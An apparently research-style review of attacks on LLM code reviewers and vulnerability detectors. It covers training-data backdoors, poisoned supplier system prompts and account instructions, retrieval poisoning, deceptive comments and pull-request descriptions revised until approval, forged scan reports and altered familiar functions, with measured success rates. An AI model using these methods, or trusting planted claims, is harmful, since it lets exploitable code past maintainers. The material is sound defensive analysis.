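Research on poisoning code models predates LLM reviewers. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Schuster and colleagues first showed that contributed training files could poison a code-completion model. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi then proposed dead code (statements that never affect the program) as a natural trigger. Later work mostly looked for triggers that are harder to notice.

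Lee and colleagues asked which training examples an attacker should choose when they can poison only a few. In one test, they trained CodeBERT, a small pre-trained code model, on 21,854 C and C++ functions from the Devign dataset to label each function defective or not. In the poisoned runs, they added a trigger to some of the defective training functions and changed their labels to "not defective". They then put the same trigger into defective test functions and counted how many the model labelled "not defective". At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker controls 21 training functions.

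The attacker could choose those functions at random or by score. To score a function, Lee and colleagues briefly trained a trial model and measured how far the trigger alone moved it towards the "not defective" label. They kept the functions with the largest shifts. The table gives the percentage of defective test functions that passed.

| Trigger | No poisoning | 0.1%, random choice | 0.1%, scored choice | 0.5%, scored choice |
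|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that is always false | 56.7 | 60.6 | 70.7 | 97.3 |
| Dead statement that varies each time | 55.8 | 58.3 | 73.9 | 98.1 |
| Assertion that is always true | 50.8 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 98.3 |
| Renamed function | 63.4 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 99.7 |
| Number rewritten as an equivalent expression | 58.1 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 87.2 |

The column for the unpoisoned model is the baseline for the others. That model missed more than half of the defective functions, so an attack success rate of 61% may consist almost entirely of defects the model would have missed anyway. With the renamed-function trigger, 21 poisoned examples cut the share of defects caught from about 37% to 7%. With the rewritten-number trigger, the same number of examples changed the result by about three points, less than the variation between training runs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 109 functions, the backdoor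 was strong for every trigger.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning, because the poisoned models' average accuracy on code without the trigger stayed within 0.6 points of the clean model's 63.1%. The attacker also didn't need an exact copy of the target model. When Lee and colleagues used a model of a different design to choose the examples, at a 0.3% poisoning rate, the attack's success rate fell by at most 3.0 points.

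With an accuracy of 63.1%, this detector is also far from a current LLM reviewer. CodeBERT reads one function and returns a label, with no prompt, explanation or tools. The result applies most directly to teams that train their own classifiers on public vulnerability data, which an outsider may be able to contribute to. The detectors OpenVul and VulnLLM-R also had extra training on vulnerability examples, so they could be poisoned in a similar way. The CodeBERT figures don't show how many bad examples that would take.

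### How few documents a backdoor needs

Large general-purpose models learn mostly from public web text, and an attacker can't realistically write 0.1% of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage matters at all. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of text.

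At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but the extra text didn't make the poisoning less effective. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing eight-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

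This finding contradicts the assumption that a huge training set by itself makes a model safer from poisoning, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages can backdoor a code reviewer. The planted behaviours in these experiments were gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with harmful requests. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. A backdoor that makes a model misjudge one kind of flaw when it sees a trigger, but otherwise review code properly, is subtler and could require more documents. Commercial models may also be much larger than 13 billion parameters, and they go through further training before release.

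Further training might weaken a backdoor, but the evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues continued training some backdoored models on only clean text, and the language-switching behaviour faded slowly, at rates that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. An older review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that standard safety fine-tuning usually does little to remove a backdoor. These findings come from different backdoors and different kinds of training, so a deployer can't use either to predict how long a backdoor in a code reviewer would last.

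### Poisoned code generators

Much of the research on poisoned code models concerns models that write code. A poisoned generator adds a flaw that a sound reviewer may still catch, whereas a poisoned detector passes a flaw that somebody else wrote. Success rates from experiments on one therefore can't be used as estimates for the other.

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), which predates the current generation of reviewers, put 160 poisoned files among 80,000 to make a 350-million-parameter model suggest insecure code. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model to write code with poor input validation when the developer's own code followed a particular formatting style. The model did so in up to 95% of cases with that style, and its scores on standard coding tests fell by less than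 6%.

A backdoor's trigger may look like ordinary code to a reviewer. Tran and colleagues found that 68% of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub enforce a code style on pull requests. If such a style triggered a backdoor in a detector, every file in the project would contain the trigger without anyone having to add it. Their experiment doesn't show that this would work on a detector.

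Some teams use the same model to write code and to review it. A supplier who tampered with that model could in principle make it both write flawed code and miss the flaws in review, so the two uses share a row in the list of what an attacker can change. Using a second model from a different supplier for one of the tasks would at least separate the two uses.

### Why a defence against one leaves the other open

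A model can be deceived by false comments in the code it reviews even if nobody has tampered with its training data. Good training data contains many accurate comments, so a model learns that comments carry information about the code. An attacker exploits this by writing false ones.

A carefully written system prompt can't remove a backdoor, because the prompt is part of C and the backdoor is in θ′. If training has taught the model to answer "safe" whenever a certain function name appears, an instruction to distrust comments doesn't change that association. The prompt's author also can't warn the model about a trigger they don't know. CodeBERT has no prompt to strengthen. In a larger model, a new prompt might happen to disrupt the backdoor, and so might stripping comments if the trigger is in one. But the backdoor would remain in the weights, and an attacker could still use it by finding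 another way to deliver the trigger.

The backdoor in Tran and colleagues' poisoned generator survived prefix tuning, which learns a set of numbers to place ahead of the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. Such a prefix works somewhat like an optimised prompt. If such a prefix doesn't reliably switch off a backdoor, there is little reason to expect a paragraph of instructions to do so, though a detector might respond differently from a generator.

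### What the reviewer keeps between reviews

Reviewers also rely on stored material that is in neither the submission nor the weights. This material enters the formula through C but persists from one review to the next. An attacker who changes it can affect many later reviews, much as poisoning does, without training anything. Papers often call this a backdoor too. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) divides backdoor attacks into input-based, weight-based, inference-based and agent-based kinds, so a deployer who reads that a reviewer "has a backdoor" still needs to find out where it is.

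#### Instructions from the supplier

Some platforms let a developer customise a general model with a system prompt and offer the result to others without showing them the prompt. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, considered a malicious developer. They planted instructions for the model to review code normally unless it contained a certain odd piece of syntax, and then to answer "safe". The attack succeeded 92.7% of the time on average across four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With an honest prompt, the same syntax produced a "safe" answer only 3.7% of the time, so the high success rate was due to the planted instruction.

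The test had only 47 Python samples. The models were also poor reviewers in this setup, averaging 46% accuracy under the honest prompt and 58% under the backdoored one. In four other programming languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer in 5% to 21% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 55% to 84%. Buyers should worry more that the instructions were hard to spot. Chen and colleagues had an automated auditor inspect them, and it missed them in at least 60% of runs across the coding tasks. A team that can't read its reviewer's system prompt has to trust the supplier as much as if the supplier had trained the model.

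#### Account-level instructions

The operator's own account can also contain an attacker's instructions. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung et al., 2026) studies an outsider who has stolen the password to a developer's ChatGPT account. The outsider edits the account's Custom Instructions, which ChatGPT adds to every prompt. In June 2025, such an edit triggered no notification, even when it came from another continent, and the instructions didn't appear in the chat window. In a second version of the attack, a malicious browser extension leaves the displayed answer unchanged but substitutes vulnerable code when the developer copies it.

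Ryu and colleagues tested code generation with GPT-4o, not review. Seven of eight participants in the account experiment, and 10 of 13 in the extension experiment, submitted code with both planted flaws. These small samples measure whether people notice bad code, not how often an attack on a reviewer would succeed. But the same access to an account or browser could be used to attack code review. If a reviewer runs under an account with standing instructions, someone who stole the password could instruct it to overlook a class of flaw in every project it reviews. A browser extension could likewise show a maintainer an approval that the model never gave. C, S and θ would then all be sound, and only the displayed verdict would be false.

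#### Retrieval stores and examples

A submitter's comments can change which past cases Vul-RAG retrieves. Someone who can write to the store of cases could also plant a false entry for later reviews to retrieve. The closest evidence comes from attacks that place poisoned worked examples in a prompt. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) describes these as backdoors that need no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues adapted one of them, BadChain, to their vulnerability-detection task, where its average success rate was about 56%. An attack on a retrieval store would be harder because the reviewer must first retrieve the planted entry.

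#### Saved memory, rule files and later training

The argument for the remaining cases rests on how the systems work, not on measurements. Some assistants save notes from one session and read them in the next. If a reviewing model did this with contributors' replies, a stranger could write "this project checks for null pointers elsewhere" in one pull request and benefit from that claim in later ones. A repository rule file such as AGENTS.md works in much the same way once a change to it is merged, but the project's history records who made the change and when, whereas notes in a supplier's database may have no such record.

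Training on past reviews can turn a review-time attack into poisoning. Suppose a company fine-tunes its reviewer each quarter on merged pull requests and labels every approved one "safe". An attacker who gets vulnerable code approved with a particular kind of comment also adds a vulnerable example to the training set, marked by that comment and falsely labeled safe. Lee and colleagues' attack uses the same combination of vulnerable code, mark and false label. A handful of approvals might not be enough, since 21 randomly chosen examples had little effect for most of their triggers. But the attacker could add more each quarter, and removing the original comments from the repository wouldn't undo what the model had learned.

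### Three questions for sorting an attack

A deployer gains more from asking what the attacker wrote, when the reviewer reads it, and what restores correct behaviour than from arguing about whether one of these cases counts as poisoning.

| What the attacker wrote | When the reviewer reads it | What restores correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A comment or pull-request text | In that review, and in later scans if a comment merges | Removing the text |
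| A repository rule file | In every review after the merge | Reverting the file |
| A saved note or retrieval entry | Whenever the reviewer loads or retrieves it | Deleting the entry, or restoring an earlier copy of the store |
| Account instructions | In every review under that account | Restoring the setting and securing the account |
| A customised reviewer's system prompt | In every review by that product | Replacing the prompt or the product |
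| A browser extension | Never, since it acts after the verdict | Removing the extension |
| Training examples | During training only | Trusted weights, or retraining without the examples |

In every row, the deployer also has to recheck what the reviewer approved while the attack was in effect. The answer to the middle question shows how far back to go. A misleading title may require rechecking only one pull request. Altered account instructions require rechecking everything approved since the alteration, which the team can date only if somebody logged the change.

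The questions can also guide an investigation. Suppose a reviewer approved `is_admin`, and a user later crashed the service with an unregistered name. The maintainers could run the same submission several more times with a trusted system prompt, an empty memory and no retrieved entries. If the reviewer consistently flags the function, the fault was probably in the stored material, and they can restore the original prompt, memory and entries one at a time to find it. If the reviewer still approves the function, they can remove the comments and pull-request text and run the review again.

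If a function passes even then, there are two possible explanations. The reviewer may be bad at detecting this kind of flaw, or something in the executable code may be acting as a trigger. Testing other functions with the same flaw, with and without the suspicious feature, would show whether the feature matters. It wouldn't prove poisoning, because an odd feature can also mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. Lee and colleagues could tell the difference because they had also trained a model without the poison and ran it on the same functions. A customer of a hosted model rarely has such a model for comparison, and may have to switch to another supplier's model without learning which explanation was right.

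## Checking whether comments and pull-request text change the verdict

If a reviewer passes `is_admin` with a reassuring comment above it but flags the same function without the comment, the comment probably caused the false negative. Five studies from 2026 made such comparisons, changing only comments, names or pull-request text. Their results varied widely. Thornton found no measurable effect, while Wu and Nita-Rotaru eventually got every flaw they tried past one of their detectors.

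### Claims the reviewer can't check

Suppose again that a comment above `is_admin` says every caller has already rejected unregistered names. A reviewer that sees only the function can't tell whether this is true. The attack works when the reviewer treats the comment as evidence and drops the warning.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru call this tendency the "comment trust prior". It is hard to eliminate because checking a claim can take far more work than making it. If someone writes in a comment that a formal proof ruled out the null pointer, the reviewer would have to redo the proof to be sure.

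In one case, OpenVul detected that a program freed memory and then passed the old pointer to another function. It inferred that, unless the other function made its own copy, this would be a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has freed. The attacker claimed in a comment that a static analyser had confirmed the copy, and OpenVul judged the code safe. It had read the visible lines correctly, and only its final inference changed.

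Multi-step detectors failed in additional ways. In 70% of the successful attacks on VulTrial, the model instance that looks for flaws accepted the comment outright. In the other 30%, it objected, but the instance defending the code repeated the comment's claim and the review board agreed. In half of the successful attacks on Vul-RAG, the comment displaced the decisive past case. In the other half, the model used the comment to explain why that case didn't apply.

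### Fixed comments on 100 short programs

Thornton wrote 100 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known flaw. Eight models reviewed the programs without comments and again with comments meant to prevent detection, such as claims that a security team had approved the code.

| Model | Caught without comments | Caught with comments | Newly missed | Newly caught | p |
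|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

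The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the programs on which a model's answer changed. If the comments had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like a coin toss. DeepSeek Chat's answer changed on six programs, once towards a miss and five times towards a detection. The chance of a split at least that uneven is

p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.219,

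which is nowhere near the usual threshold of 0.05. Across all eight models, 48 detections became misses and 53 misses became detections.

Thornton's results are good evidence that one fixed set of comments doesn't greatly reduce detection on short programs, but weaker evidence that the comments have no effect. For Llama 3.3, a rough 95% interval runs from about 8 percentage points fewer misses to 10 points more, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Thornton also ran each combination only once, so we can't tell which of the 48 new misses the comments caused and which were chance. An attacker would care more about those individual cases than about the average. With the comments added, three commercial models missed an authorisation flaw in the same Java program.

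The scoring may also hide some cases in which a comment misled the model. A reply counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, such as its name, so a model that repeated the comment's denial of the flaw could score as having found it. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same keywords apply to the versions with and without the comment, but this error can occur only when there is a comment to repeat. An audit found one such error in 14 replies to the more elaborate comments, too small a sample to estimate how common it is.

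Those elaborate comments, which included fake sign-offs by named reviewers and citations of real security standards, worked no better than the simpler ones. However, Thornton tried the elaborate comments only on the first 30 programs, which were easier than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had caught every flaw in those 30 without comments.

### Comments that answer the reviewer's reasoning

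Wu and Nita-Rotaru gave the attacker the detector's explanation. Their attacking model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, first wrote a working function that contained a null-pointer flaw. If the detector flagged it, the attacker searched the explanation for the assumption behind the verdict, then wrote comments that contradicted that assumption. The comments came in ten styles, including short notes, fake test results, reports from named analysis tools and step-by-step security analyses.

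The table shows how often a detector's verdict changed from "vulnerable" to "benign", counting only flaws it had caught in the plain code. The fixed comment was a single line above the flaw asserting that the pointer was not null.

| Detector | Underlying model | Fixed comment | First ten tailored comments | After up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 10.5% | 81.7% | 97.4% |
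| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 6.3% | 62.8% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 43.2% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 17.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The fixed comment mostly failed, much as Thornton's did. Wu and Nita-Rotaru attribute the tailored comments' greater success to tailoring, but the attacker also had more tries with them. The attacker had one try with the fixed comment and ten with the tailored ones, only one of which had to work. A fairer comparison gives each kind of comment one try. A tailored comment in the same short style changed 32.0% of verdicts across the four detectors on the first attempt, while the fixed comment changed 39 of 438, or 8.9%. So tailoring helps a great deal, and having many attempts helps further.

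Chance may also have contributed to the final column, though it can't account for the first-attempt results. VulTrial caught 105 of the 125 flaws in the main experiment but only 98 in the fixed-comment experiment on the same code, so its answers evidently vary. If a detector passed a flawed function at random 2% of the time, 60 independent queries would produce at least one such pass in 70% of cases. Resubmitting the plain code 60 times would show how many of the successes were due to chance.

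Success also depended on style. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru carried each style through all its revisions, step-by-step analyses succeeded most often, at 81.1%, followed by reports from named tools at 70% to 74% and a plain note at 68.7%. A disabled assertion succeeded 52.0% of the time, and fake test results 46.4%. In one case, VulnLLM-R's reasoning included the objection that passing tests might not cover unusual inputs. In another, it treated the disabled assertion as a sign that nothing enforced the check. Claims about absent evidence worked better when there was no obvious reason to discount them.

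The attack also worked on use-after-free flaws, with success rates of 95.2% against OpenVul, 73.1% against Vul-RAG and 100% against the other two. Both kinds of flaw depend on what happens elsewhere in the program, which helps an attacker make claims about code that the detector can't see.

### Forged names, framing and tool reports

A reviewer can also read reassuring claims outside the code. Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on three kinds of context, each in a reassuring and an alarming version. For the first, they attributed the code to either a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. For the second, they described the task as either confirming that the code met security standards or looking for threats. For the third, they reported that an earlier automated analysis had found the code either safe or vulnerable.

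All eight models were susceptible, meaning that the share of code they flagged depended on which version they were given. The gap between versions averaged 33.2% when the task description changed, 23.5% when the earlier result changed and 18.4% when the author changed. In the last two cases, some models shifted in the unexpected direction, for example by flagging more of the code attributed to the senior engineer. The models were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible on flaws that require reasoning about what the code means as on flaws with a recognisable surface pattern.

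For an attacker, the ranking of the three matters less than who can write each one. The task description has the largest effect, but the operator normally writes it, so a submitter can't edit it directly. A submitter might forge the author's name. They could also paste a fake scan report into the pull-request description, though a reviewer that receives real scan results through a separate channel could compare the report with them.

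Shahriar and colleagues combined such signals to attack a simulated scanner in a build pipeline. They forged commit metadata and added a fabricated scan report. The attack suppressed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities that a model had detected before. Combining several signals had a stronger effect than using one alone.

Reassuring context made the models flag less code, both vulnerable and safe, and alarming context made them flag more of both, often without identifying the real flaw. Their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code didn't change. A model that flags nearly everything can therefore appear to provide much less protection under attack, even though many of its original warnings were worthless.

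### Descriptions revised until the reviewer approves

*When AI Agrees Too Much*, a study that first appeared in March 2026, shows the same problem in more detail. Gong and colleagues call this study CBI, short for "contextual-bias injection", and cite it under another title, *Measuring and Exploiting Contextual Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*. The study's researchers first asked six models to review 247 vulnerable files and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. They compared a neutral prompt with one asserting that the code didn't contain that type of flaw.

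| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Fixed files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged, reassuring prompt | Fixed files flagged, reassuring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
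| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell sharply under the reassuring prompt, but under the neutral prompt the model had flagged almost every fixed file too. The researchers read the models' explanations for flagging vulnerable files and found that between 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) pointed to an issue unrelated to the known flaw. Some flags on fixed files may have been right, since a file can contain more than one flaw. Even so, most of these models could barely distinguish vulnerable files from fixed ones, so the reassuring prompt could not make them much worse at it.

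The reassurance in this first test was in the prompt, which an outsider doesn't usually control, but in the second test it was in the pull request. The researchers tried to reintroduce 33 known vulnerabilities into private copies of 20 real projects by reversing the developers' fixes. Claude Code and CodeRabbit reviewed the changes. Descriptions written from fixed templates failed and could backfire by raising suspicion. The researchers then had a language model revise the description after each rejection, using the reviewer's objections, until the reviewer approved the change. Reviewers approved 32 of the 33 this way.

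In one of these cases, a pull request to Strapi, an open-source content management system, deleted a check that limited a user's queries to records the user could access. Its revised description included what looked like a mathematical proof that the check was unnecessary. The reviewer praised the analysis and gave the change the maximum security score. Withholding the pull-request text restored detection in every affected case, which is strong evidence that the text caused the misses.

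### A benchmark of misleading pull requests

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) also reversed real security fixes, but tested how far an attacker can get without the effort of revising a description. It gave each resulting change 15 different descriptions. Some presented the change as routine maintenance, while others claimed that a colleague had already approved it, cited outside guidance or appealed to urgency. Eight review agents could search the repository and inspect the change before deciding. Their instructions didn't mention security.

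Melo and colleagues started with 2,250 pull requests and kept the 1,062 that at least one of two inexpensive models had approved. Pull requests that claimed prior approval, posed as bug fixes or cited invented expert assessments passed this filter most often, while the inexpensive models caught most changes described as refactoring. The code was the same under each description, so the wording must have affected the result. Because the filter removed the easy cases, approval rates on the rest can't serve as estimates for ordinary pull requests.

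The researchers also measured whether an agent that rejected a change had identified the actual vulnerability, since it might have objected only to the style. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did so more than 80% of the time for SQL injection and for code injection, in which an attacker gets the program to run their own code. For use-after-free flaws, they scored 30% and 20%, respectively. An agent that doesn't notice a flaw may approve the change however it is described, so some apparent persuasion in such a test may be a failure to detect the flaw.

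### The October 2026 reruns

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which examines how far LLM auditors defer to static-analysis findings, compares Thornton's result with those of Shahriar and colleagues, *ALIBI* and the CBI study. Gong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they ran three of the attacks on the same 159 vulnerabilities. They used two coding agents as reviewers, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5.

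| Attack | What the attacker could do | Successes against Sonnet 5 | Successes against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | Revise a comment after each rejection | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| CBI | Revise the title and description after each rejection | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| SEVRA | Submit the change five times, with a different description each time | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |

Two successes in 159 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 4.5%, and 13 successes give an interval of 4.8% to 13.5%. Some of these successes may not have been caused by the text, because Gong and colleagues also counted flaws that the reviewer would have missed anyway. They tested an exploit on every approved version, but this shouldn't have lowered the counts much, because comments and descriptions don't change the executable code and they had already confirmed that the exploits worked.

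### Explaining the disagreement

Several things changed between the original experiments and the reruns.

| | Wu and Nita-Rotaru | CBI study | Reruns by Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Four detectors using small Qwen models, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o | Claude Code and CodeRabbit, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 among the models | Claude Code with Sonnet 5, Codex with GPT-5.5 |
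| Repository access | Judges one function | Can search the project | Can search the project |
| Runs submitted code | No | Not a tested factor | Yes |
| Flaws | 125 null-pointer flaws in C and C++ | 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 projects | 159 known vulnerabilities of 84 types in eight languages |
| Adaptation | Ten comment styles, revised using the detector's reasoning | Description revised using the reviewer's objections | Comment or description revised using the reviewer's objections |
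| Attempts | Up to 61 detector calls | Up to ten revisions | Five reviews |
| Success | 91.2% to 100% | 32 of 33 | ALIBI 2 and 2, CBI 13 and 2 |

Adaptation is the best-tested explanation, and it accounts for much of the gap between Thornton's result and that of Wu and Nita-Rotaru. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried both a fixed comment and tailored comments on the same detectors, and only the tailored ones worked reliably. The CBI study found the same contrast between fixed templates and revised descriptions. Thornton's result is compatible with theirs because it describes an attacker who writes a comment once and never sees the reviewer's response. But adaptation can't explain why the reruns failed so often, because the attackers in the ALIBI and CBI reruns also revised their text after each rejection.

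The smaller number of attempts doesn't explain it either, at least not by itself. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment, the attacker's first step-by-step analysis changed the verdict in 36.9% of cases, so five reviews would have been plenty if Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had been equally susceptible. Gong and colleagues point out that all 17 of the CBI attack's original successes against Claude Code came within four revisions. Their rerun also allowed four revisions after the initial submission. More attempts might still have produced a few more successes.

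Newer models are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is only indirect. In the CBI study, the reassuring prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate by 6.9 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 93.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash is from roughly the same generation as GPT-4o-mini but lost only 16.2 points, so age isn't the only factor. The CBI rerun succeeded 13 times against one reviewer and twice against the other, but those reviewers differed in both the model and the software around it. Nobody has run the original ALIBI detectors with only the model changed to a newer one.

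Some evidence also suggests that a strong model isn't enough. GPT-5.5 reviewed the code in both Melo and colleagues' benchmark and the reruns. In the benchmark, its instructions left out security, and it often failed to identify use-after-free flaws. In the reruns, its instructions included security and it could run code, and each of the text and comment attacks succeeded only twice. The two sets of flaws differ too much to tell which change explains the difference in results.

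In principle, repository access should help against false comments, because the reviewer can open the callers of `is_admin` and check. But the reviewers in the CBI study could also search the project, and revised descriptions still misled them. Access doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will look in the right place. Access may protect better against a specific claim about one caller than against a long argument about how authorisation works, but no experiment has compared the two.

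The ability to run code might help more, since no further text can explain away a crash that contradicts a comment. This is also conjecture, because Gong and colleagues didn't repeat the text and comment attacks with code execution switched off. Even with code execution, the reviewer has to think of the right test.

The type of flaw probably explains part of the gap, but how much is unknown. Shahriar and colleagues found some kinds of flaw more susceptible than others, and Wu and Nita-Rotaru's rates differed somewhat between use-after-free and null-pointer flaws. Both experiments used C and C++, while only nine of Gong and colleagues' 159 cases were in C. If false comments work best when memory safety depends on distant code, the newer benchmark contained fewer cases where they would work well.

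The experiments also differed in whether the reviewer could see earlier attempts. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker queried a private detector, which judged each version without seeing the failed ones. In the ALIBI and CBI reruns, the attacker revised a single pull request, and the reviewer could read its own earlier objections and was instructed to check that the contributor had resolved them. A new comment above unchanged code doesn't resolve a request to add a null check, and the history makes this easy to see. An attacker who rehearsed privately and submitted only the successful version would leave no such history. The reruns didn't test this attacker, so a project with a public reviewer shouldn't assume that the 1.3% applies.

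The attackers also differed. Gong and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to write the text, and their version of ALIBI revised one fabricated security analysis rather than ten styles of comment. Restricting the attack to one style probably weakened it only slightly, since step-by-step analyses alone had reached 81.1% in the original study. But reimplementing someone else's attack can weaken it in ways that are hard to see from the results.

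Researchers could separate these explanations by running the original comment attack on one current reviewer while removing code execution, repository access and the review history one at a time. Until someone does this, the low rates in the reruns have been shown only for reviewers that have all three. A reviewer that receives a single function and answers in one call is much closer to the detectors that Wu and Nita-Rotaru defeated, even if its model is newer.

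## Checking whether revised code wins approval while still exploitable

The comment and description attacks left the program unchanged, so a reviewer could keep pointing to the same faulty line. A contributor who can edit the code can also write it in a form that the model misreads, or fix what the reviewer complained about and leave another way to exploit the program.

### Familiar functions with a small deviation

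Programmers often write the same short functions, such as a sort or a test for whether a letter is a vowel. A language model has seen so many versions of these that it may assume what one does without working through the code. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste et al., 2025) describes an attack that exploits this habit. The attacker changes one detail of a familiar function so that it returns a different result, for example by leaving one vowel out of the vowel test, and makes the program branch on that result. The program then takes one branch when it runs, while a model that assumes the usual behaviour expects the other.

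If P is the familiar function and P′ the altered one, the attack needs

exec(P′) ≠ exec(P), but f(P′) ≈ f(P),

where exec is what happens when the function runs and f is what the model thinks happens. An attacker could use the mismatch to hide harmful code in a branch that the model believes never runs, or to show the model a safety check that never takes effect. A helper placed in front of `is_admin` might look as if it rejects unregistered names but let some of them through, and the null pointer would still be reachable.

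Bernstein and colleagues wrote 50 short Python functions with the help of language models and combined each with ten altered functions. They asked three models what each program would output, ten times per combination. As a control, they also inserted the familiar functions unaltered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original program | Familiar function added | Altered function added |
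|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 93.5 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3 | 77.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2 | 88.2 | 24.1 |

The control shows that the extra code didn't simply make the programs too hard to follow. The ten alterations also worked on other models, although the researchers had used only GPT-4o to find them. Replacing the names in the inserted functions with random strings made little difference. Adding a system prompt that explained the attack and gave an example left the models' average at 16.7%.

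These figures come from asking models to predict a program's output, not to judge whether code was vulnerable or fit to merge, so a deployer can't read them as miss rates for a pull request reviewer. Bernstein and colleagues also assume that nobody runs the program, but a reviewer that ran it would see the true output. The three models are also old. In a smaller exploratory test, the reasoning models o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the output correctly despite most of the alterations, though one alteration still cut their accuracy from 100% to 13%. A list of known alterations would be a weak defence, because an automated search kept finding new ones for a few cents each.

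### Renamed variables, dead code and decoys

Other edits are meant to preserve the program's behaviour. Two of the edits that Sun and colleagues tested change ordinary code, one by renaming a variable and the other by adding a branch that can never run. Each edit contained a string of characters that the researchers had optimised on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to push that model's verdict towards "benign". They then used the same strings on six other models. The last three columns give the percentage of correct detections that an edit reversed.

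| Model | Vulnerable functions caught before the attack (%) | Renamed variable | Branch that never runs | At least one of five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4 | 26.9 | 63.2 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 59.8 | 99.7 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 | 4.7 | 72.1 | 95.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 31.1 | 19.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 44.0 |

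The final column is much higher because it also counts comments and inactive preprocessor text. The borrowed strings don't seem to have had much effect in renaming, since random new names alone reversed 7% to 30% of detections. But access to the target's weights can matter a great deal. When Sun and colleagues optimised the new name on CodeAstra itself, renaming reversed 85.4% of its detections.

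It isn't clear how much protection the models offered before the code was edited. CodeAstra flagged 69.1% of vulnerable functions but also about 70% of harmless ones, so its warnings didn't help distinguish between them. GPT-5-mini flagged 54% of harmless functions. The researchers also didn't run the edited programs to confirm that the flaws still worked, and about 9% of the renamed functions they tested no longer compiled.

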